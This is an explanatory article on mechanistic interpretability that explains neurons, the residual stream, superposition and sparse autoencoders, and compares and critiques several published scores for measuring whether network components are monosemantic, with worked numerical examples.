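# Measuring monosemanticity and modularity in neural network components

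## What it means for a part of a network to represent one feature

A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines these steps by adjusting the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the outputs are good. Training doesn't produce a description of what each part of the network does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out, usually by dividing the network into components and studying what each one does.

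Neural networks would be much easier to interpret if they were modular and their components were monosemantic. A component is monosemantic when it represents one feature. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents and uses. A network is modular when its parts do separate jobs. Researchers cannot observe monosemanticity or modularity directly, so they use other measurements as evidence.

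### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers (a vector) and produces another. A neuron is one hidden unit of a layer, and its activation is the single number it produces for a given input. In the simplest case, the neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common nonlinear function, ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero, so the neuron is either off or on to some degree.

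Most current language models are transformers, which handle text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe it as a shared communication channel. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each part takes the current vector h as its input and adds its output back on. Leaving aside some rescaling:

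h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP, which contains the neurons, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Because every part only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus all contributions so far.

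Researchers look at single neurons because an MLP applies its activation function to each number in the hidden layer separately. This gives the layer a privileged basis, meaning that its individual axes matter to the computation. The residual stream has no privileged basis, since you could rotate its axes, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same model.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. A neuron can therefore be described by what activates it or by what it adds when active, and the two descriptions may differ. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), by the same researchers, describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program,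 and when it concerns the writer of the Gospel of John. This neuron seems to mix unrelated features when judged by its inputs, but it has a single function when judged by its output.

Many recent models, including Llama, OLMo and Gemma, use gated neurons, which complicate the picture. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting such neurons, set out the commonest kind, SwiGLU. Each neuron has a gate vector g and an "in" vector u on the input side, and an output vector w. For a stream vector x,

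activation = Swish(g · x) × (u · x), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and the neuron adds activation × w to the stream. Swish is close to z when z is large and positive, close to zero when z is large and negative, and dips slightly below zero in between (never past about −0.28). So when the gate value g · x is positive, the activation takes its sign from u · x and can be large in either direction. A negative activation adds the reverse of w. When the gate value is negative the activation is usually small, and its sign flips.

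Gerstner and Schütze studied a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector corresponds to the word "again". Its gate and "in" vectors are very similar, so they expected the two values to share a sign and the activation to be mostly positive. The activation was mostly negative, because in 67.7% of cases the gate value was positive and the "in" value negative. The strongest of these cases came before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead", where the neuron suppresses "again". In another 17.34% of cases both values were negative, which made the activation positive. The strongest of these came where "again" was the right next word or a plausible one, as after "once". The other two sign combinations showed no obvious pattern. It is unclear whether this neuron has one function, two, or one plus some noise. Because a neuron's positive and negative activations can behave so differently,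 some researchers count each sign as a separate unit, which Cammarata calls a pole in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

### What counts as one feature

Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in a network's activations that predicts whether a concept is present and causally affects how the network responds to it. In practice, most researchers take this structure to be a direction, and they measure the feature's strength in a vector by projecting the vector onto that direction. A single neuron is the special case of a direction that lies along one axis. But Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that satisfying formal definitions of a feature are elusive.

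A polysemantic component represents several unrelated features. Barez and colleagues count a neuron as polysemantic only if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and intervening on those activations changes the behaviour connected with both. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, though Cammarata now disputes the usual interpretation of such cases. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

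These definitions all depend on counting concepts, and nothing in the network determines the count. A neuron that responds to saloons, lorries and buses could be said to represent three concepts, or just one, vehicles. Cammarata raises the same question about closely related idioms in two languages. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, add that responses that look unrelated may share a regularity that is visible only to someone who understands the computation they serve. A commenter on the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagined a researcher who knows little thermodynamics examining a direction that tracks entropy. The direction responds both when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, and the researcher, not knowing that both raise entropy, would wrongly label it polysemantic.

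A component can also be wrongly judged monosemantic, because a vague enough description ("things found on web pages") will cover almost anything. To guard against this, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the component at a chosen granularity and scores how much better that description predicts activations on fresh examples than an uninformative guess does. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, which finds five different criteria in use for the word, likewise ties the verdict to a chosen granularity. A claim that a component is monosemantic is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the granularity. Even then, the component may not fit human vocabulary, since *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that a structurally well-defined unit can encode distinctions that match no human category.

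### Polysemanticity is an observation, superposition an explanation

Researchers observe polysemanticity when they look at what a neuron responds to. Superposition is a hypothesis about why it happens, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. If there are more features than neurons, some neurons must take part in several. But polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. Two neurons can represent two features in orthogonal directions, and both neurons will be polysemantic if each direction involves both of them.

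Suppose a network tracks two unrelated properties, p (the text is in French) and q (the text is computer code), and that its two neurons have activations

n₁ = (p + q)/√2 and n₂ = (p − q)/√2

French alone gives activations of 0.71 and 0.71, and code alone gives 0.71 and −0.71. Each neuron responds to both properties, so each is polysemantic. But there are only two features for two neurons, and the feature directions are at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees therefore separates the features completely, with (n₁ + n₂)/√2 equal to p and (n₁ − n₂)/√2 equal to q.

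If we add a third property, r, the three directions cannot all be perpendicular in a plane. Spaced evenly, they are 120 degrees apart, and French at full strength reads as −½ on the other two directions. A network can tolerate this interference by discarding negative readings, provided the properties seldom occur together. When French and code do occur together, each reads at half strength. This arrangement is called superposition, and no rotation undoes it. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions, which makes the hypothesis plausible for large models.

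Bricken and colleagues found another way a neuron can become polysemantic, without any crowding of directions. They consider a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts the next token perfectly when A is present and otherwise assigns equal probability to three tokens, for an average loss (a measure of how far off the predictions are) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the polysemantic neuron. No change of axes or cleverer decomposition could separate A from B in this neuron, because its activation is identical for both.

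A polysemantic neuron alone is weak evidence for superposition. Barez and colleagues cite a result by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature, and they still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

### Dictionaries, ablations and blocks

If superposition is common, the right components are directions that outnumber the neurons, and something has to find them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the one under study. It rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

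x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

Each d is a direction of length one, each f records how strongly that entry is present, and b and bₑ are constant offsets. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the f values, which drives most of them to zero. (Without the fixed length, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every f and stretching every d.) Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries. Sharkey and colleagues prefer to call an entry a latent, because "feature" already has too many meanings. The distinction is useful because a latent is something the autoencoder learned, and it may not match a feature of the original network. The reconstruction also loses information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*,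 estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of that time into a language model usually cut its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

Ablation means removing a component's contribution to see what changes. The simplest version sets the activation to zero. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* describes an early case in which researchers zeroed twenty units of an image-generating network and more than half of the tree pixels vanished from the picture. But if a neuron's activation stays between 4 and 6 on every input, setting it to zero removes a constant that later layers have always received, and the damage may have little to do with any information the neuron carried. Mean ablation sets the activation to its average, 5, and so removes only the variation. However, the average can be a value the neuron never takes. For example,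 a neuron that is at 10 on one input in ten and otherwise off has an average of 1.

The choice of baseline can change an autoencoder's score. A common score is the share of the loss that the autoencoder recovers relative to zero ablation. If the original model has a loss of 2, zeroing the layer raises it to 10, and using the autoencoder's version gives 2.8, the score is 90%, even though a rise from 2 to 2.8 would severely degrade a language model. The researcher leogao complained that scores are inflated in this way in a reply to Bushnaq.

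A component can be a single neuron or latent, but it can also be a block, which is any group of units that researchers treat as one component, such as a cluster of neurons, a subspace (all the combinations of a few directions), a whole layer, or an expert. An expert is one of many small MLPs in a layer of a mixture-of-experts model, where a router sends each token through only a few of them. Sharkey and colleagues think that experts might become individually interpretable if there were enough of them and each were active rarely enough, whereas whole layers look too coarse. Whether a block is monosemantic does not follow from whether its members are. In the French-and-code example, neither neuron is monosemantic, but the diagonal line between their axes is. A layer of 10,000 monosemantic neurons, each representing a different feature, would represent 10,000 features as a block.

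### Why it matters, and what could count as evidence

Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to Korean text, but also to citations and HTTP requests, among other inputs. Someone using it to detect when a model is handling Korean would get false positives. Deleting it might weaken the model's Korean and would probably disturb its handling of the other inputs too. If a component did only one job, a person could reason about it in isolation, monitor it, or remove it without side effects. Some of this already works with ordinary neurons. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, and found that these generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

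Researchers have looked for four kinds of evidence that a component does one job. If a component represents one feature, the inputs that activate it should resemble one another. If features are rare in the data, a component that represents one should be active on few inputs and need few connections. If a component plays one causal role, removing it should damage one ability and leave the others intact. And if two components do separate jobs, the effect of changing both at once should roughly equal the sum of the effects of changing each alone.

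## The view that the inputs which activate a component should belong together

The most direct way to find out what a component represents is to look at what activates it. On this view, the inputs that activate a component determine its meaning, so a neuron that is active only on pictures of parrots represents parrots. If the inputs that activate a component have nothing in common, that is evidence that the component is polysemantic.

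This criterion is practical because researchers can apply it without understanding the rest of the network. They can run a large dataset through a model, record every component's activations, and have a program check whether each component's inputs belong together. This works even for dictionaries of a hundred thousand latents, which are too many to inspect by hand.

Early work compared components with a fixed list of concepts. For Network Dissection (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues used images in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials. They measured how well the region where a unit was active matched the outlines for each concept, and labelled the unit with the best match, such as "dog". Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, point out that this method finds one label per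 unit and was never meant for units that match several concepts.

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) avoids the need for labels by using small artificial networks whose features are known in advance. It scores each neuron by dividing the neuron's strongest response to any feature by the sum of its responses to all features. A neuron that responds at 0.8 to one feature and 0.2 to another gets 0.8, and a neuron that responds to only one feature gets 1. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real model, so some later scores use the similarity between inputs instead, and others use labels that people have attached to the data.

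### Scoring the similarity between inputs

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, propose a Monosemanticity Score for image models, which measures how similar the images that activate a component are to each other. To compare two images, they use an image encoder, a separate network that turns each image into a vector, and calculate the cosine similarity s of the two vectors. The value of s is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

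Components differ in how many images they respond to, so any fixed number of top images would suit some and not others. Pach and colleagues instead use every image in the dataset and weight each pair by how strongly both images activate the component:

score = Σ ãₙ ãₘ sₙₘ / Σ ãₙ ãₘ, where both sums run over all pairs of different images

Here ãₙ is the component's activation on image n, rescaled so that its lowest activation in the dataset becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1.

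Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on each of two cat pictures, 0.5 on a picture of a car and 0 on everything else. The two cats have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.2 to the car. The pair of cats has a weight of 1 × 1 = 1, and each of the two cat-and-car pairs has a weight of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The score is

(1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.1 / 2 = 0.55

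If the neuron were silent on the car, only the pair of cats would have any weight, and the score would be 0.9.

The example needs at least one picture that does not activate the neuron. Otherwise the car would have the lowest activation in the dataset, the rescaling would turn its 0.5 into 0, and the score would be 0.9 even though the neuron responds to the car. The formula in an earlier draft, also titled *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), divides by the number of pairs instead of their total weight. With two cats, one car and one picture that does not activate the neuron, that formula would give 0.18 if the neuron responds to the car and 0.15 if it does not, so responding to an unrelated object would raise the score. This was probably a mistake in writing out the formula, since the draft reports scores of up to 1.00, which the formula could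 hardly produce.

Pach and colleagues tested several image models, including CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. With DINOv2, another model, as the encoder, they compared the individual coordinates of each model's activation vectors with the latents of sparse autoencoders trained on the same vectors. In CLIP, the best coordinate scored 0.01, while the best latent scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and the autoencoder. Even when the dictionary had no more latents than the vector had coordinates, about 90% of the latents scored higher than the coordinates.

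The best latents are not typical, however. In the draft's appendix, the highest average for CLIP's last layer is 0.23 among autoencoders that use about 20 latents per image.

The coordinates' low scores are also weaker evidence than they look. Pach and colleagues call these coordinates neurons, but most of them are axes of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect one feature per axis. The rescaling can also hide a coordinate's selectivity. Suppose a coordinate is at 10 on ten cat pictures, at −10 on one other picture, and at 0 on the remaining 989. Its high activations pick out cats perfectly, but the rescaling turns every 0 into 0.5, so the 989 irrelevant pictures all count. The 45 pairs of cats then carry only about 0.04% of the total weight, and the score is close to the average similarity of two random pictures.

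This probably explains why the coordinates in CLIP have almost identical scores, with an average of 0.0135 and a standard deviation of 0.0004 or less in every layer tested. Latents are exactly zero on most images, so the rescaling leaves those values unchanged. Part of the difference in scores between coordinates and latents therefore comes from how the formula treats components that are rarely at their minimum.

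Pach and colleagues also checked the score against human judgement by showing people the sixteen most activating images for each of two components and asking which set looked more similar and more focused on the same thing. Seventy-one people answered 1,000 questions, with three answers to each. The majority answer agreed with the score on 82.8% of questions. Agreement was 56.6%, barely better than guessing, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8. The researchers chose pairs so that small and large differences were about equally common. Most latents have fairly low scores, so two picked at random would usually have closer scores, and people would agree with the score less often.

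The score is slow to compute because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images. Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, found a way to get exactly the same number by going through the images once. For each component they keep three running totals: the sum of the activations, u = Σ ãₙ, the sum of their squares, v = Σ ãₙ², and the sum of the image vectors weighted by activation, w = Σ ãₙhₙ. Each hₙ has length one, so multiplying out the squared length of w gives

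|w|² = v + 2 Σ ãₙ ãₘ sₙₘ

In the same way, u² = v + 2 Σ ãₙ ãₘ. The score is therefore (|w|² − v) / (u² − v). For the two cats and the car, u is 2.5, v is 2.25 and |w|² is 4.45, which gives 2.2 / 4 = 0.55 as before. Computing the score this way on 65,536 images took 1.2 seconds, compared with about 25 minutes for the pairwise method.

That is fast enough to use in training. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues added a penalty, MonoLoss, equal to one minus the average score in each batch of images, and training took only about 4% longer. Most latents then scored higher. But a high score is weaker evidence when the network was trained to achieve it, because the latents may have adapted to how the encoder measures similarity. The share of a latent's images belonging to its most common class also rose, in the best case from 0.152 to 0.723, which is better evidence.

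### Using labels instead

It is harder to compare pieces of text in this way, because the meaning of a word depends on its context. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, use labelled text instead. For each component they estimate the distribution of its activations under each label, for example on news stories about sports, business, science and world affairs. They then measure how far these distributions differ:

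D = √( [H(M) − average of H(fᵢ)] / log₂ k )

Here fᵢ is the distribution under label i, k is the number of labels, M is the average of the k distributions, and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The quantity in square brackets is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no two of them overlap. Fereidouni and colleagues also set D to 1 for any component active under only one label, and they average D over all components in a layer.

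They tested two language models, with these results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Components | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | DBpedia categories | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own coordinates | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| Autoencoder, 16,000 latents | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| Autoencoder, 65,000 latents | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

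This comparison is also between latents and the coordinates of a hidden-state vector, so it does not show that latents are better than MLP neurons.

Fereidouni and colleagues introduced this score because they thought counting shared components was too crude. They had first listed the 80 components with the highest average activation for each label and measured how much the lists overlapped. For parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% for the model's coordinates and 18% for the smaller autoencoder. But a component on all the lists might have an activation of 50 on sports stories and 110 on business stories. They argue that such a component may still count as monosemantic, because its activation can be used to tell the two kinds of story apart.

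This kind of separation is useful for controlling a model. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to remove one concept at a time while leaving the others alone. One of their methods reduces an activation according to the probability that the target concept produced it. This worked better on latents than on the model's coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons, while setting the relevant components to zero worked better on latents in only 19 of 40. But a component can be useful in this way without being monosemantic. The component that is at 50 on sports and 110 on business has a D of 1 whether it represents one graded feature, such as how much the text discusses money, or two features at different strengths.

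Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, begin with a concept and ask whether a single latent captures it. Their Feature Monosemanticity Score uses decision trees, which classify examples by comparing one latent at a time with a threshold. For a concept such as toxic text, the steps are:

1. Find the latent that best separates toxic from non-toxic examples, and record its accuracy, a₀.
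2. Remove that latent, find the next best one, and record its accuracy, a₁. The local score is 2(a₀ − a₁), which is 1 if the first latent is perfect and every other latent is useless.
3. Let the tree use more and more latents, and average the improvement over a₀. The global score is one minus this average.
4. Multiply a₀ by the average of the local and global scores.

In one autoencoder for Llama-3-8B, the best latent had an accuracy of 0.75, a local score of 0.10 and a global score of 0.79. Multiplying the accuracy by the mean of the other two scores gives 0.75 × 0.445, or about 0.33. Härle and colleagues report 0.34, presumably from unrounded figures. They then trained their own autoencoders on Llama-3-8B and tested them on toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information, such as telephone numbers. The ordinary autoencoder scored 0.27 on average. A guided autoencoder,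 which is trained to tie one latent to each labelled concept, scored 0.52. The ordinary autoencoder needed an average of 41 latents to match the accuracy the guided one achieved with one.

The average of 0.27 is only 0.02 above what latents with no information about the concept would score. For such latents, a₀ would be 0.5, the local score would be 0, and the global score would be 1 because adding latents would bring no improvement, which gives 0.25. However, the ordinary autoencoder had 2,048 latents active at a time, compared with about 100 in the autoencoders that Fereidouni and colleagues used, so sparser dictionaries might score higher.

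The Feature Monosemanticity Score also penalises duplication. If two identical latents both detected a concept perfectly, removing one would make no difference, so the local score would be 0 and the overall score 0.5, even though each latent would represent exactly one feature. A more serious problem is that the score can be too high. A latent that responds to both toxic text and cookery recipes could get a perfect score if the test data contained no recipes. The score measures whether only one latent represents a concept, which doesn't establish that the latent represents only that concept.

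### Where the scores disagree

These scores can rank the same components in opposite orders. If a dataset contains many pictures labelled "cat" and many labelled "car", the neuron that has an activation of 1 on cats and 0.5 on cars has a much lower Monosemanticity Score than a neuron that responds only to cats. But its activations under the two labels never overlap, so its separability score D is 1. Its Feature Monosemanticity Score for the concept "cat" could also be 1, since a threshold of 0.75 separates the cats from the cars perfectly.

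Suppose a second neuron detects snow. Half of the cat pictures and half of the car pictures were taken in snow, and the neuron has an activation of 1 on those and 0 on the rest. Its activations have the same distribution under both labels, so D is 0. If the encoder gives snowy scenes an average similarity of 0.7 to each other, the neuron's Monosemanticity Score is 0.7. The snow neuron is then more monosemantic than the first neuron by that score, but as polysemantic as a component can be by D. It does represent one feature, but D doesn't reflect this because the pictures weren't labelled for snow.

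### Clusters and shared latents

Gupta and Kumar look for polysemanticity directly, by checking whether a component's top inputs fall into separate groups. They studied ResNet-50, an image classifier whose channels are neurons that the network applies at every position in an image. For each channel, they took the 50 image patches that activated it most, turned them into vectors with CLIP, and sorted the vectors into two to five clusters. Their Polysemanticity Index combines three measurements, S, Q and D. S is higher when the clusters are compact and far apart, Q is higher when they match the dataset's class labels, and D (unrelated to the separability score) is higher when CLIP clearly prefers one text description for each cluster over the next best.

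Any of these scores could be above zero by chance, so Gupta and Kumar compare each one with values from scrambled data. For a score S with mean μ and standard deviation σ in the scrambled data, they calculate z = (S − μ)/σ and convert it to a number between 0 and 1 with 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The index is the product of the three converted scores. A score equal to its scrambled-data mean converts to 0.5, so a channel with three such scores has an index of 0.125.

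Gupta and Kumar found that a real channel in the network's last stage had a 99% chance of scoring higher than scrambled data. They also found that channels in this stage were generally more polysemantic than those in the stage before. One channel's top patches divided almost evenly between column-like structures and foliage. Another channel, with a lower index, responded to dog faces.

The comparison for S has a problem. Gupta and Kumar describe scrambling the data by rotating all of a channel's patch vectors together, which preserves every distance and angle between them and so leaves the clusters unchanged. At most, the clustering program might find slightly different groups if it started from different random points. Yet they report that S alone perfectly distinguished real channels from scrambled data in the last stage, a result the procedure as described could not produce. A comparison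 with randomly chosen patches or an untrained network would be more informative.

They also ran an experiment on ten channels with a high index. They replaced the patch that most activated a channel with another patch from the same cluster, and the activation increased. A patch from the channel's other cluster reduced it. This shows that the content of the patches causes the channel to respond, but not how the rest of the network uses the response.

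*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) describes each image by the set of latents it activates in the autoencoder under study, so it needs neither labels nor an outside encoder. A latent counts as active if its activation exceeds its average in the training data. The similarity of two images that activate a given latent is the number of latents active for both, divided by the number active for at least one. If one image activates latents for wings, beak, feathers and sky, and another activates wings, beak, feathers and branch, their similarity is 3/5. The Tversky Monosemanticity Score of the wings latent is the average similarity over up to 1,000 pairs of images that activate it.

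The idea is that a latent for bird wings will usually be active alongside latents for beaks and feathers, whereas a polysemantic latent will be active alongside a more varied set of latents. Filus and Pokuciński tested this on three image models (CLIP, BLIP2 and DINOv3), with 18 autoencoders for each. For DINOv3, the resulting ranking of latents was close to the Monosemanticity Score's, with a correlation above 0.75 for 16 of the 18 autoencoders. For CLIP, the correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.90.

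For example, the Tversky score and the Monosemanticity Score ranked two latents in a DINOv3 autoencoder in opposite orders. One latent responded to islands and musical instruments and had a Tversky score of 0.12. The other responded to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food and had a Tversky score of 0.05. The Monosemanticity Score was around 0.3 for both, but higher for the second. The Tversky ranking seems closer to how a person would rank them, although neither latent looks monosemantic.

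Filus and Pokuciński also trained classifiers on the latents, then deleted the latents that mattered most for each class. The classifiers tended to lose more accuracy on that class when the autoencoder had a higher average score. With four latents deleted, the correlation between average score and accuracy loss in CLIP was 0.86 for the Tversky score and 0.65 for the Monosemanticity Score. In DINOv3, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.89. But sparser autoencoders often had both higher scores and larger accuracy losses, so sparsity may account for some of this relationship.

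The Tversky score is circular in its own way, because the dictionary being tested also supplies the measure of similarity. If an autoencoder learned ten copies of the same latent, images that activate one copy would share all ten, which would raise the scores. Filus and Pokuciński suggest checking for this by measuring how much the original model's vectors vary among the images that activate a latent.

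### What the scores depend on

The Monosemanticity Score depends heavily on the choice of encoder. Filus and Pokuciński found that two random images had an average similarity of 0.52 in CLIP but only 0.07 in DINOv3, because CLIP's vectors all point in roughly the same direction. A component that responded to images at random would therefore score about 0.52 with CLIP and 0.07 with DINOv3. The appendix to the draft of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* shows the same effect. The coordinates of CLIP's last layer have an average score of about 0.01 when the encoder is DINOv2 and 0.48 when it is a smaller version of CLIP.

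Rescaling each score to (score − b)/(1 − b) removes much of this difference. Here b is the average score of the coordinates, which is close to the similarity of random pairs, so a component that does no better than chance gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. For one of the autoencoders on CLIP's last layer, the average latent scores 0.23 with DINOv2 and 0.62 with CLIP before rescaling, and 0.22 and 0.27 after. People also agreed with the score about equally often whichever encoder was used. The choice of encoder therefore strongly affects the size of a score but has much less effect on which of two clearly different components ranks higher.

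Inputs can share a feature without being similar overall, and a correction cannot solve this problem. A latent that represents the colour red might respond to buses, apples and sunsets. An encoder that groups pictures by the objects in them will place these pictures far apart, and the pictures will activate few other latents in common, so both the Monosemanticity Score and the Tversky score will be low. Both scores will be high for a latent that responds to close-up pictures of koalas, so they favour specific features over general ones. The "John" neuron in Llama presents a similar difficulty, because its inputs have only the next word in common.

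Scores that use labels also depend on which labels are chosen. The same autoencoder with 65,000 latents has a separability of 0.709 on news topics and 0.446 on emotions, although only the text and the labels differed between the two tests. The breadth of a label matters too. Härle and colleagues suggest that toxicity had the lowest score with guided training (0.37, against 0.62 for private information) because it covers several concepts, including hate speech and profanity. Gupta and Kumar use open-ended text descriptions instead, but their scores depend on the text encoder. When they recalculated the description component of their index with a different encoder, the new results had a correlation of only about 0.21 with the original ones.

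Most of the scores also need a rule for which activations to count. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* acknowledges that its cut-off for calling a neuron monosemantic is arbitrary, though any fixed cut-off still allows comparisons between models. The choice matters more in Gupta and Kumar's index, where using the top 40 patches instead of the top 50 produced a channel ranking that correlated with the original at only about 0.42. The index of any single channel is therefore not very reliable. The Tversky score counts any activation above the latent's average, so it can treat weak and strong activations alike. A latent that is at 10 on one image in a hundred and otherwise silent has an average of 0.1, so an activation of 0.2 would count as much as one of 10.

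Finally, the results depend on the dataset. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an early transformer language model. The sentences that most activated a neuron in one dataset often had an obvious theme, but those from another dataset had a different one. Bolukbasi's team attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the narrowness of ordinary text datasets. For example, a neuron that responds to any list of surnames will seem to represent football in sports reports and botany in papers about plants.

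Researchers have since become more careful to look beyond a latent's strongest activations. Bricken and colleagues had a person judge examples from the whole range of activations, and the Monosemanticity Score uses every image in the dataset. But the result still depends on which dataset is used. Pach and colleagues, Gupta and Kumar, and Filus and Pokuciński all worked mainly with ImageNet or smaller versions of it, which consist largely of photographs of single objects. In these datasets, a latent that responds to both parrots and X-rays would appear to respond only to parrots.

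### Weak activations

Even with an ideal dataset, a coherent set of top inputs shows only what a component does when it is strongly active. Suppose a latent activates at 1 on each of twenty cat pictures and at 0.1 on each of a thousand unrelated pictures. Its top sixteen pictures are all cats, but its activations add up to 20 on the cats and 100 on the unrelated pictures. Human agreement with the Monosemanticity Score doesn't resolve this problem, because participants in that study saw only the top sixteen images for each component.

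The score itself does better, since it covers the whole dataset. If the cats have a similarity of 0.9 and all other pairs 0.01, this latent scores about 0.03. But if there were only twenty unrelated pictures instead of a thousand, it would score about 0.74. A component can therefore score well and still have unrelated weak activations. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues show a latent in a CLIP autoencoder that ranked 426th out of several thousand. Its strongest activations were on polar bears and ice, but its weaker ones included sports and food. In an autoencoder trained with MonoLoss, the same latent responded mostly to bears at every strength, yet it ranked lower, at 592nd.

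Weak activations of this kind might be evidence of a second feature, or they might be interference from superposition, which might not affect what later layers compute. An activation of 0.1 still changes the vector that later layers receive, but whether the change matters depends on those layers. A component's effects can also be broader than the set of inputs that activate it. Pach and colleagues found that artificially activating a latent for golden retrievers could make a model that describes images mention any kind of dog. To find out whether the weak activations matter, a researcher would have to remove them and see whether the model's output changes.

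## The view that sparse activity and sparse wiring reveal single features

On this view, a component that is seldom active is more likely to represent a single feature, because most features are rare in the data. For example, Bricken and colleagues found that only 0.13% of the tokens in their training data were in Arabic script, so a component that represented only Arabic script would be inactive on more than 99% of tokens. A latent that is strongly active on twenty cat pictures and weakly active on a thousand unrelated ones looks suspicious partly because it is active so often.

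The same reasoning applies to a description of a whole layer. In the earlier example of a network that tracks French and computer code, French text alone activates both neurons but only one of the two diagonal directions. The neurons and the directions both describe the layer exactly, but the directions match the features and have fewer active parts. If only a few features are present at a time, a description that doesn't match the features will usually need more active parts than one that does.

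Sparsity matters even more when there are more features than dimensions. If three feature directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, equal amounts of them add up to zero. French at a strength of 1 therefore gives the same vector as French at 1.5 with the other two features at 0.5 each. But if the features seldom occur together, the vector is far more likely to come from French alone.

### Different quantities called sparsity

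Researchers use the word sparsity for several quantities:

- A component's firing rate is the share of inputs on which it is active.
- The L0 of an activation vector is the number of components active on one input, usually averaged over many inputs.
- The L0 of a network's weights is the number of weights that are not zero.
- The size of a circuit is the number of components, or of connections between them, that the network needs for one task.

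The average L0 of the activations equals the sum of the latents' firing rates. In a dictionary of 16,000 latents with an average L0 of 80, the average latent is active on 0.5% of inputs (80/16,000). But one latent could be active on every input without changing the average much, so a low L0 does not show that any particular latent is rarely active.

Sparse activity can also occur without sparse wiring, and vice versa. A neuron that is active on one token in 10,000 may still have a nonzero weight to every coordinate of the residual stream. And a task may depend on only a few neurons even though each also contributes to many other tasks.

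### How sparsity became a training target

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed that small networks can learn to use superposition when the useful features are sparse in the training data. This suggested two ways to get monosemantic components. Researchers could train a model with activations so sparse that superposition never arises, or they could search an ordinary model's activations for the sparse features.

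Bricken and colleagues took the first approach as far as training models in which only one neuron is active at a time, which rules out superposition. Some neurons were still polysemantic, because merging features can lower the loss, as in the earlier example with features A to D. Even the lowest possible L0 therefore does not guarantee monosemantic neurons.

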